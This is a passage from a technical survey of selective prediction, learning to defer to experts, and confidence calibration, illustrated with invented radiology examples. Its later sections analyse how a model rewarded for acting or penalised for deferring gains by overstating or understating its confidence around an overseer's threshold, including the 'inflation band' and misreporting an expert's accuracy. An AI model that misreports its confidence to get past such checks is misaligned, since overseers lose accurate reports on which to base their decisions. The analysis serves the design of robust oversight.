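These sources overlap, because a more capable model usually ranks its answers better. In the paper's tests on photos, more capable networks came closer to the ideal. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, made the confidences more accurate but left the shortfall largely unchanged. With more than two classes, it can change the order of cases, but not by much. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because it reordered the cases. Most of this evidence comes from images and synthetic data, and the paper's work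 on language models is preliminary.

### Overconfidence from noise alone

Even if a model's errors about its own accuracy cancel out on average, they will not cancel out among the cases it answers. Suppose the true probability of being right is 0.6 on half the cases and 0.8 on the other half, and that each report is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, equally often. The model answers when the report is at least 0.7. The four combinations are equally common:

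| True probability | Report | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | yes |

Over all cases, the average report and the average true probability are both 0.7. Among the answered cases, the average report is 0.767 and the average true probability is 0.733. The model is overconfident by 3.3 percentage points on the cases it answers, although it gains nothing from a high report and would have made the same reports without a threshold.

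The gap between reported confidence and accuracy arises because the threshold removes cases where the report was too low and keeps those where it was too high. Raising the threshold to 0.8 widens the gap to 10 percentage points, because the model then answers only the cases with a report of 0.9 and is right on 80% of them.

Overconfidence among answered cases is therefore not evidence of inflation. This kind of overconfidence is also easy to correct with held-out data, which show that the cases reported at 0.9 are right 80% of the time and those reported at 0.5 are right 60% of the time. If the developer replaces these reports with 0.8 and 0.6, the average report among the answered cases falls to 0.733, which equals their average true probability.

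### Language and vision-language models

With language models, the results depend heavily on how confidence is estimated. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with asking the same model to check its answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the check reduced the error rate of Qwen-7B, a small open model, from 36.9% to 27.1% at 80% coverage. If users would accept a 10% error rate, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions instead of 0.9%. But on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, the check reduced the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and using the answer's total log-probability instead reduced it to 37.5%.

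Held-out thresholds can also work for long texts. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a language model replaces claims it is unsure of with vaguer ones instead of dropping them. With thresholds chosen on held-out prompts, the error rates on new prompts were close to the targets. A strict accuracy requirement may still mean that few outputs are accepted. Priye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, on calls to software tools. The threshold let calls through freely when 70% of them had to be right, but almost none when the requirement was 90%.

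In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model saw up to 18 frames of each video and stated its confidence. Ortiz then repeated the test with 6 frames.

| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
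| Selective risk at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

With 18 frames, the answers above the threshold were also well calibrated. The model was right on 91% of the 189 answers it gave with a confidence of 90% or more, so noise in its reported confidence did little harm there.

Ortiz regards the results with 6 frames as a failure, because the model lost two-thirds of its evidence while its average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. That seems too harsh, since accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so calibrated confidence should have fallen by about the same amount, and the same threshold still gave the same error rate. His results for token probabilities support his concern better. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

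### When the cases change

A threshold chosen on held-out cases works as intended on new cases only if they come from the same source. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data, and its risk-coverage performance fell further below the ideal. With artificially corrupted photos, the shortfall grew as the corruption got worse.

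Priye and colleagues tested a certificate for a model that sorts users' requests by type, with a target of 90% correct among the requests it answers. When 30% of the requests were of no type the model knew, only 75.3% of its answers were right. An operator who knew the new mix exactly could reweight the held-out cases to match it. This raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the model then answered only 45.5% of requests.

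Reweighting does not help if the requests look the same but the right answers have changed. When this change was mild, recalibrating on new labelled cases brought precision back to 91.3% but cut coverage by about half. When the researchers doubled its severity, the recalibrated model declined every request.

Some guarantees allow for limited change. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) lets the mix of inputs change, provided that no kind of input becomes more common by more than a fixed factor and that the chance of error on any given input stays the same. The score and the list of thresholds must also be fixed in advance.

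### When scores respond to the threshold

The guarantees above assume that using a threshold does not change the cases or the scores. Researchers call a system performative when deploying it changes the data it receives, as when people reword their loan applications to suit an automated screener. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies how to choose a threshold in that situation. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that a related guarantee can still hold if the response to deployment is weak enough for the system to reach a stable state. The amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − L)², where L measures the strength of the response. Compared with no response (L = 0), it is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

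A model rewarded for clearing the threshold could break the guarantee even if the mix of cases stayed the same. Suppose a hospital tests the scan-reading model on 1,000 held-out scans. The model gives 600 of them a confidence of 75% or more and is wrong on 60, for a selective risk of 10%. It gives another 100 a confidence between 70% and 75% and is wrong on 27. The hospital sets the threshold at 75%, and further training then rewards the model for each scan it completes alone. If the model learns to report 75% on scans it would previously have put between 70% and 75%, it will answer 700 of every 1,000 scans and be wrong on 87, for a selective risk of 12.4%. Reweighting the held-out scans would not correct for this, because the mix of scans has not changed.

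## How does the decision change when an expert takes the declined cases?

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty, c, to every declined case. When a radiologist reads the declined scans, the actual penalty for declining a scan is the radiologist's chance of misreading it, which varies from scan to scan. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty, the model would decline these cases. But if the doctor who receives them is even less accurate, patients may do better when the model answers.

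### The system loss and the optimal rule

Let g(x) again be 1 if the model answers case x and 0 if it doesn't. The system loss is the error rate of the model and the expert together:

system loss = average of g(x) · [model wrong] + (1 − g(x)) · [expert wrong].

Each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so only the error of whoever decides the case counts. Let p be the model's chance of being right on a case and e the expert's. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − e. The model should therefore defer when

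e > p.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove this for any number of classes. They also allow a fee c for consulting the expert, measured on a scale where an error counts as a loss of 1. The model should then defer when e − c > p.

The table compares this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.8 on four invented scans.

| Scan | Model right (p) | Radiologist right (e) | Fixed threshold of 0.8 | Optimal rule |
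|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.95 | model answers | defer |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | defer | model answers |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | defer | defer |
| D | 0.90 | 0.85 | model answers | model answers |

The fixed threshold gives 3.05 expected right answers, the same as if the model kept all four scans. The radiologist alone would get 3.10, and the optimal rule gives 3.25.

If the radiologist has time for only one scan, the model should defer the one with the largest gap between e and p, which is A or C. A rule based on the model's confidence alone would send scan B, where the radiologist is more likely to be wrong than the model.

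If the radiologist were right on 80% of scans of every kind, the optimal rule would be a fixed threshold of 0.8. Madras and colleagues prove the general result that learning to defer reduces to abstention with a fixed penalty when the expert's loss is the same on every case.

Here e is the probability that the expert is right, conditional only on the model's input. A radiologist may also know the patient's history, so two scans that look identical to the model can differ in difficulty for the radiologist. The model can only use the radiologist's average accuracy over such scans. The extra knowledge can also let the radiologist outperform even the best possible classifier that uses only the scan.

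### Training the model around the expert

The simplest way to apply the rule is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare the classifier's confidence with the expert's predicted chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a classifier trained this way can't adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses, which matters when the classifier is too simple to be accurate on every kind of case.

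Suppose half the scans are sharp and half are blurred, and a radiologist is right on 70% of the sharp ones and 95% of the blurred ones. A small model could be right on 80% of both kinds, or it could specialize and be right on 90% of the sharp scans and 60% of the blurred ones. Working alone, the first version is right on 80% of all scans and the second on 75%. If the radiologist reads the blurred scans, overall accuracy is 87.5% with the first version and 92.5% with the second. A developer who trains the model without accounting for the radiologist would therefore choose the first version, even though the second makes the combined system more accurate.

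Training the two parts together means minimizing the system loss, which can't be done directly. Developers train neural networks by making many small adjustments to their internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But a small adjustment usually changes no decision, so it leaves the number of errors unchanged and doesn't show which direction would lower the system loss.

Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that training can lower step by step. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the original loss, given unlimited data and a free choice of functions. Without consistency, a developer could minimize the surrogate perfectly and still get a model that defers the wrong cases.

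### Adding a "defer" output

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. A network that sorts scans into K classes gets K + 1 outputs, and a function called softmax makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Each training case needs the correct label y and the expert's own answer m. If s(y) is the output for the correct label and s(defer) is the extra output, the loss is

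−log s(y) − [m = y] · log s(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right. Every case thus rewards a high output for the correct label, and cases that the expert got right also reward a high output for "defer". At test time, the network defers if "defer" has the highest output.

Suppose a scan has a 0.7 chance of showing a tumour and a 0.3 chance of not showing one, and the expert is right on 80% of such scans. The expected loss is

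−0.7 log s(tumour) − 0.3 log s(no tumour) − 0.8 log s(defer).

A sum of this form is lowest when the outputs are proportional to their weights (the logarithmic score is strictly proper for the same reason). The weights add up to 1.8, so the best outputs are:

- tumour: 0.7/1.8 = 0.389
- no tumour: 0.3/1.8 = 0.167
- defer: 0.8/1.8 = 0.444

The network correctly defers, since 0.8 is greater than 0.7. In general, the best outputs are the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy, each divided by 1 + e. Dividing them by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the surrogate is consistent.

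### When the expert's estimated accuracy exceeds 100%

An operator may want to know e, the probability that the expert is right, for instance to decide which scans need a second radiologist. At the optimum, s(defer) = e/(1 + e), so the operator can recover e as s(defer)/(1 − s(defer)). In the example, that is 0.444/0.556, or 0.8.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this estimate often fails. An output of 0.5 means that the expert is always right, but the network can output higher values, and 0.6 would mean that the expert is right 150% of the time. The formula also magnifies small errors. If the output in the example were 0.05 too high, the estimate of e would rise from 0.8 to about 0.98.

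A test of this used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test photos. Capping these estimates at 1 left an expected calibration error of 7.58 percentage points and made the expert look certain to be right on many photos.

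Their remedy replaces the shared softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers. Each of the first K estimates the probability that the case belongs to one class, and the last estimates the probability that the expert will be right. In the example, the outputs should be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, so the operator can read e directly. This one-versus-all loss is also consistent, and the calibration error fell to 3.01 points. Its drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

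Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that the problem comes from treating all K + 1 outputs alike, not from softmax. They prove that, within a broad family of consistent surrogates, any loss that does this leads to an estimate of the expert's accuracy with no upper limit. The outputs differ because the class probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 whatever those probabilities are.

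Their own loss keeps softmax for the classes and handles the last output, "defer", separately. If each output is written as a positive weight and w is the weight for "defer", the estimate of e is w divided by the sum of all the weights except the largest class weight. With class weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this is w/(0.3 + w), which is always below 1. It equals 0.7 exactly when w is 0.7, so "defer" has the highest weight exactly when the estimate of e is above the top class probability. For an expert with e = 0.8, w is 1.2.

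The next table gives some of their results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The simulated expert was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The last column shows the error rate when the expert could take at most 10% of the photos.

| Loss | System error | Coverage | Calibration error for e (points) | System error with at most 10% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 24.1% | 60.3% | 18.7 | 42.3% |
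| One-versus-all | 22.8% | 79.8% | 6.1 | 27.2% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.5% | 92.6% | 5.6 | 22.5% |

Models trained with the three losses have similar system errors but leave very different amounts of work to the expert. The model trained with the original loss deferred about 40% of the photos, and it did badly when it had to answer most of those itself. With a better expert, one that was right 94% of the time on the same 60 classes, all three models had system errors between 18.7% and 19.6%, but their coverage ranged from 40% to 85%. A hospital might therefore notice no difference between them until it ran short of radiologists and the model had to answer more of the deferred cases itself.

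### When the model is too simple for consistency to help

Consistency guarantees assume that a model can represent any function, which real models can't. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) study a case where the expert is perfect on one side of a straight line, and a second straight line separates the two classes on the other side. A linear deferral rule and a linear classifier could together make no errors, but none of the earlier methods they tested found a good pair. The linear pair that minimizes a smooth surrogate loss can differ from the pair that makes the fewest errors.

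They call a surrogate realizable-consistent if minimizing it within a limited family of models finds an error-free pair whenever the family contains one. They propose a surrogate with this property for a large class of families, including linear ones.

Finding such a pair can still take too long. The paper proves that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, even when an error-free pair exists. The proof uses an expert who always gives the same answer, say "no tumour". The system then reports a tumour only if the deferral rule keeps the case and the classifier predicts one, so the two lines must together mark out the tumour region. Researchers already knew that finding two such lines is hard. For moderately sized problems, the paper gives an exact method that uses standard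 optimization software to search the possible combinations of errors and deferrals.

Mozannar and Sontag used a simpler method for limited models, multiplying the classifier's part of the loss by a weight α on cases the expert got right. Setting α below 1 makes those cases count less in training, so the model is fitted more to the cases the expert got wrong. But as Verma and Nalisnick point out, the loss is consistent only at α = 1.

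### Several experts and paid advice

With several experts, the system should choose the one with the lowest expected loss plus fee. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, add a second choice, which is what extra information to buy for that expert. The system makes both choices before it sees the information. Here are invented figures for one scan, with the model counted as an expert who charges nothing:

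| Who decides | Chance of error | Fees | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Radiologist | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Radiologist with an earlier scan | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Specialist | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Specialist with an earlier scan | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Retrieving the earlier scan adds 0.08 to the loss. This is worthwhile for the radiologist, whose error rate falls by 0.11 with the scan, but not for the specialist, whose error rate falls by 0.01. The radiologist would be the best choice here even without the scan, but in other cases the right advice can make a weaker expert the better option.

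Montreuil and colleagues prove that an obvious way to train such a system, multiplying a smooth loss for choosing the expert by a smooth loss for choosing the advice, is inconsistent. Suppose the first expert has an expected penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But with one common choice of smooth loss, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. The system picks the lower score, so it chooses the second expert. The first expert's score is higher only because it includes the penalty with advice, even though the system would never request advice for that expert.

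Giving each combination of expert and advice its own output restores consistency. However, Montreuil and colleagues cite evidence that losses of this kind can underfit, so the trained system fits even its training data poorly. One reason may be that the outputs must add up to 1. If the scan with a 0.7 chance of showing a tumour could go to any of four experts, each right 80% of the time, the weights would add up to 4.2. The best output for "tumour" would then fall from 0.389 to 0.167, and each expert's would be 0.190. The gap between the two, which decides the case, would shrink from 0.056 to 0.024.

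Training data may also be incomplete, because buying every kind of advice for every case is expensive. A developer may instead buy one of four sources at random for each case and count each observed result four times to compensate. The estimates are right on average but noisy. Montreuil and colleagues reduce the noise by using an expert whose unaided answer is known for every training case. Suppose this reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, and a paid option is wrong 10% of the time when the reference expert is right and 60% of the time when the reference expert is wrong. The paid option's error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Every training case, including those with no paid advice, helps to estimate the reference expert's error rate. In tests on two datasets, one of which involves checking factual claims against retrieved text, their method had the lowest average loss at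 every fee when it could train on all the advice. These losses were measured on development data, which developers also use to make design choices, so they may somewhat understate the loss on new cases.

### Deferral in medical screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study with real experts discussed here. It used a system called CoDoC, which leaves the diagnostic model unchanged because hospitals often can't modify a commercial product. CoDoC takes the model's confidence score and estimates from past cases whether the model or the clinicians do better at that score. It defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they do better.

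They tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a method flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
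| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first CoDoC setting, both figures were slightly higher than for double reading, which means about 200 fewer false alarms for roughly the same number of cancers found. The number of human readings also fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The second setting is harder to judge because it would find about 14 more cancers but raise about 250 more false alarms. Its specificity counted as no worse than that of double reading only because the study's criterion allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points.

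CoDoC did not always help. The same researchers tested it with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using images from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three systems but did not improve the two best. It gained almost nothing with those two even when the researchers let the deferral rule use up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it to the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage. This is the expected result under the optimal rule if the radiologists are no better than the model at any score.

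*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares ways for a model and physicians to share the work of reading chest X-rays of patients who may have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Accuracy was 86.9% when the model read the X-ray first and deferred to a physician if it was uncertain, and 82.4% when the physician read it first and deferred to the model. The model alone scored 84.7% and physicians alone 80.8%. The 95% confidence intervals for the model alone and the model with deferral overlap considerably, so the benefit of adding the physician is uncertain. The reduction in physicians' work is clearer, since the model could decide up to 79% of cases.

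### Do people decide differently on deferred cases?

CoDoC's results rely on old records of mammograms that clinicians had read as part of their normal work, not because a model had deferred to them. If people behave differently when they know that a model has passed them a case, the decision to defer should use their e under those conditions rather than the e in the records.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested how information from a model affects people's accuracy on the cases it defers. Participants judged whether an animal was present in each of 80 deferred photos from automatic wildlife cameras. For each photo, they saw the model's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both or neither. Participants were significantly more accurate when they saw only the deferral message.

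The choice of photos helps explain why hiding the prediction worked. The researchers chose them so that the model was wrong on half, which made its predictions worthless. But participants had practised on ten photos where the model was right on nine, so they had reason to trust it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome effect among 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician judged three patients without a model and then six with one. The model showed all its predictions to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld the harmful predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

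On the conditions where the model's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who were told that the model had deferred missed needed treatments significantly more often than clinicians working without a model, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Some may have taken the deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they all had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this.

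The experiment can't show how well a real deferral rule would work, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The clinicians always judged the unaided cases first, so tiredness could account for some of the difference between the unaided and aided results. Tiredness can't explain the difference between the two groups that saw the model, because those groups were assigned at random.

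A change in the expert's behaviour can reverse the right decision. Suppose a model has a 0.78 chance of being right on a scan, and old records show that radiologists are right on 80% of such scans. The model should defer. But if radiologists are right on only 75% once they know the model has deferred, the model should answer. A hospital would therefore have to measure e on cases its radiologists receive as deferrals. It would also have to weigh the two kinds of error separately, since missing a treatment for respiratory failure may, as Jabbour and colleagues note, do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

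### What the system loss leaves out

The system loss counts errors equally whether the model or the expert makes them, and it gives no credit for keeping a case. The developer fits the model to past cases, and the model's estimates of p and e can be badly wrong (some exceed 100%), but the loss does not reward misreporting either one.

If the model were rewarded for each case it keeps, it could gain by overstating p, as with the earlier bonus for answering, or by understating e. At p = 0.72 and e = 0.75, the model should defer. But if the hospital relied on the model's reports of both values, the model could keep the case by reporting e as 0.70, so the hospital would need to check the model's estimates of the radiologist's accuracy as well as its confidence in its own answers.

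## When does a threshold make it pay to overstate confidence?

Suppose a hospital lets a model file its reading of a scan whenever the model reports a confidence, r, of at least 75%. The hospital can't see the model's actual confidence, p, so the model can control which scans it keeps through the r it reports. Whether it gains by overstating p depends on what it receives for right answers, wrong answers and deferred scans. The hospital itself gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for a deferral, so filing and deferring have the same expected value for the hospital when p is 75%.

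| What the model receives | Right | Wrong | Deferred | The model gains by acting when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own score | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A fee for every scan it keeps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (always) |
| The hospital's score, with a cost for deferring | 1 | −3 | −0.4 | 0.65 |
| The hospital's score, with a reward for deferring | 1 | −3 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

### The model bears the user's costs

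If the model receives the hospital's own score, it gains nothing by overstating its confidence to clear the threshold. But it also has no reason to report its confidence exactly, because its score depends only on which side of the threshold the report falls.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, makes this point about human experts who care about the decisions based on their forecasts. If the expert and the decision maker always prefer the same decision, a misreport makes the expert worse off exactly when it changes the decision. The hospital then gets the right decisions, but a doctor who reads the model's reports as probabilities could be misled.

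### Errors cost the model nothing

A model that receives a fee for every scan it keeps will always report at least 75% confidence, even at p = 0.05. Paying the fee only for right answers doesn't help, because wrong answers still carry no penalty and the model gains by guessing, as a student does on a test that doesn't penalize errors.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a new software feature is worth 10 to a programmer, writing it herself takes effort she values at 5, and the agent's fee is 2. If the agent succeeds with probability p, she expects 10p − 2 from delegating and gets 5 from doing the work herself, so she should delegate when p is above 0.7. Half the tasks are easy for the agent (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.3). Some agents honestly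 report which kind of task they have. The rest are strategic, and in a single round they do best by reporting high confidence every time.

If half the agents are honest, 100 tasks produce 75 high-confidence reports, 50 on easy tasks and 25 on hard ones. The average chance of success after such a report is 0.7, so the programmer is indifferent between delegating and not. If fewer agents are honest, she does better to write everything herself. She then loses the benefit of delegating the easy tasks, and the honest agents lose their fees.

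When the same user and agent meet again, failures can damage the agent's reputation, but Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is still not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so an agent could overstate its confidence without harming its reputation. An agent may also gain by understating its confidence. The user sees the agent's performance only when she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can hide this by getting her to keep the task. Agents understate only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority. Agents that care mostly about the immediate fee overstate.

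### Deferring costs the model something

A model may bear the full penalty for errors and also lose something when it defers, for instance because its developer counts deferred scans as unfinished work. Call this cost d. With the penalty for errors set at t/(1 − t), the expected score for acting is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Deferring is worth −d, so acting is better when

p > t − d(1 − t).

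With t = 0.75 and d = 0.4, the model's own cut-off is 0.65, so it will overstate its confidence on every scan with p between 0.65 and 0.75. At p = 0.70, for example, acting is worth −0.2 to the model and deferring −0.4, so it reports at least 75% and the hospital loses 0.2 points on average.

The same d lowers the model's cut-off by less when the threshold is higher, because the penalty for errors is larger. At a threshold of 90%, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, the cut-off is 86%. But if d is as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, the cut-off falls to zero and the model always acts, as it would if errors carried no penalty.

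A reward for deferring has the opposite effect. If the model receives 0.4 points for each scan it defers, its cut-off rises to 0.85, and it understates its confidence on scans with p between 0.75 and 0.85. A hospital that rewards deferral to stop overstatement could therefore end up with too many deferred scans.

### The inflation band

These payoffs determine which scans the model keeps but not how far it exaggerates. Now suppose the developer also applies the Brier score to every report. Let β be the weight that the model's reward puts on this score, and let γ be what the model gains from being allowed to act, whatever the outcome. Leaving out the part of the Brier loss that is the same for every report, the model's expected payoff is

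γ · [r ≥ t] − β(r − p)²,

where the bracket is 1 if the report clears the threshold and 0 otherwise.

If p is above t, the model can report p and receive γ without any penalty. If p is below t, only two reports are worth considering. Reporting p gives a payoff of 0. Reporting exactly t gives γ − β(t − p)², and any higher report adds to the penalty without gaining anything more. The model therefore inflates its report when

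t − p < √(γ/β).

The approval prize, γ/β, is the value of being allowed to act relative to the weight on accuracy. With a prize of 0.01 and a threshold of 75%, a model gains by reporting 75% whenever its actual confidence is between 65% and 75%. At 72%, the overstatement adds a penalty of 0.0009 and gains the prize of 0.01. At 60%, the penalty would be 0.0225, more than the prize, so the model reports 60% and defers.

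Inflation is therefore concentrated just below the threshold, and the inflated reports all land exactly on it, a pattern called bunching. Small prizes still matter because the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. Cutting the prize a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only narrows the band below the threshold from 10 percentage points to 1.

Boutilier finds a similar square-root bound for a decision maker who tries to cancel out the expert's stake but knows it only approximately. If the decision maker knows what each decision is worth to the expert to within δ, and makes the same kind of estimate for every decision, the expert's report will be within √(2δ/m) of the truth, where m measures how sharply the score penalizes misreporting. For the Brier score, m is 2, so the bound is √δ.

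Boutilier also notes that the incentive to misreport is greatest at the boundary between two decisions, where the decision maker is indifferent between them. A single misreport from just below the threshold therefore does little harm, but the total harm can be large if misreports come from a wide band below it.

### What a naive threshold costs

The break-even probability is the probability of success at which an overseer expects to gain as much from letting a model act as from deferring. Suppose the overseer gains 0.6 when an action succeeds, loses 0.4 when it fails and gets 0 from deferring. If the probability of success is p, the expected gain from letting the model act is p − 0.4, so the break-even probability is 0.4. (The stake, meaning the difference between the payoffs for success and failure, is 1.) A naive overseer would set the threshold at the break-even probability.

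In an example from Lovén and Tarkoma, the approval prize is 0.09, whose square root is 0.3. With the naive threshold, the model reports 0.4 on every case where p is between 0.1 and 0.4:

| p | Penalty for reporting 0.4 | Report | Allowed to act? | Overseer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1225 | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.40 | yes | −0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.40 | yes | −0.10 |
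| 0.50 | – | 0.50 | yes | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | – | 0.90 | yes | 0.50 |

If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, truthful reports would give the overseer an average of 0.18 per case, the integral of p − 0.4 from 0.4 to 1. Inflated reports reduce that average by 0.045, the integral of 0.4 − p from 0.1 to 0.4, so the overseer loses a quarter of the possible gain.

The model now acts on 90% of cases instead of 60%, and its success rate when it acts falls from 70% to 55%. Thirty per cent of its reports are exactly 0.4, and those cases succeed only 25% of the time. The threshold is still better than letting the model act on everything, which would give the overseer 0.10 per case. But if the prize rose to 0.16, every case below 0.4 would fall inside the band, and the threshold would no longer screen out any cases.

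### Why a proper score doesn't prevent this

The problem extends beyond the Brier score and sharp thresholds. Boutilier imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. The forecaster's total payoff is the score for the forecast plus the benefit from the mayor's decision. Boutilier proves that truthful reporting is optimal for every belief only if this total is a proper score. An ordinary proper score ignores the benefit from the decision, so the total is generally not proper.

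Let h(r) be what a report of r obtains beyond the Brier score, whatever the outcome, and set γ and β to 1. If truthful reporting is always best, h can't rise by more than 0.01 between reports of 0.5 and 0.6. Otherwise a model with p = 0.5 would do better by reporting 0.6, which adds only 0.1² to its expected Brier penalty. The same limit applied to ten steps of 0.01 allows a rise of at most 0.0001 each, or 0.001 in total, and a thousand steps of 0.0001 allow at most 0.00001 in total. As the steps shrink, the possible rise goes to zero. The same argument in the other direction rules out a fall, so h must be the same for every report.

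The argument assumes that the extra payoff doesn't depend on whether the model is right. If the model instead bears the user's losses, its payoff from the decision is already a proper score. Adding the Brier score makes the total strictly proper, so this model should report p exactly.

A model can also have a reason to misreport even if it has no stake in the decision. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied decision makers who learn the outcome only of the option they choose. Suppose a hospital gives patients whichever of two treatments has the higher predicted chance of success, then scores the prediction for that treatment with the Brier score. The true chances are 0.6 and 0.1. If the model reports these truthfully, the hospital chooses the better treatment and the model's expected penalty is 0.24. The model can reduce that penalty to 0.09 by reporting 0 for the better treatment and 0.1 for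 the worse one, which leads the hospital to choose the worse one.

Thresholds have the same problem if nobody learns what would have happened in the deferred cases. When an overseer rejects a coding agent's change, for example, there may be no result to score. If the agent receives a Brier penalty only when it acts, then at p = 0.80 its penalty averages 0.16 for acting and is zero for deferring. It will understate its confidence to avoid acting, unless being allowed to act is worth more than 0.16. If the developer instead awards one point minus the penalty when the agent acts, acting always scores higher than deferring, so the agent will report 75% even at p = 0.05. When the developer scores every case, adding a point to every score doesn't change the agent's incentives. The inflation band calculated above therefore depends on scoring the deferred cases too.

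Proper scores fail for another reason when a prediction changes the event, as when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that a forecaster can then improve its score by influencing what happens, even if nobody makes a decision that benefits the forecaster.

### How far a smooth rule moves the report

An overseer can replace the sharp threshold with a probability of approval, q(r), that rises gradually with the report. For this case Lovén and Tarkoma give a formula for the model's best report, which holds approximately when the approval prize is small:

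r ≈ p + (γ/β) · q′(p)/G″(p).

The shift equals the approval prize, γ/β, times the slope of the approval rule, q′(p), divided by the curvature of the score, G″(p). The slope is how much a slightly higher report improves the chance of approval, and the curvature measures how quickly the penalty grows as the report moves away from p. A score that punishes small exaggerations more heavily therefore reduces the shift.

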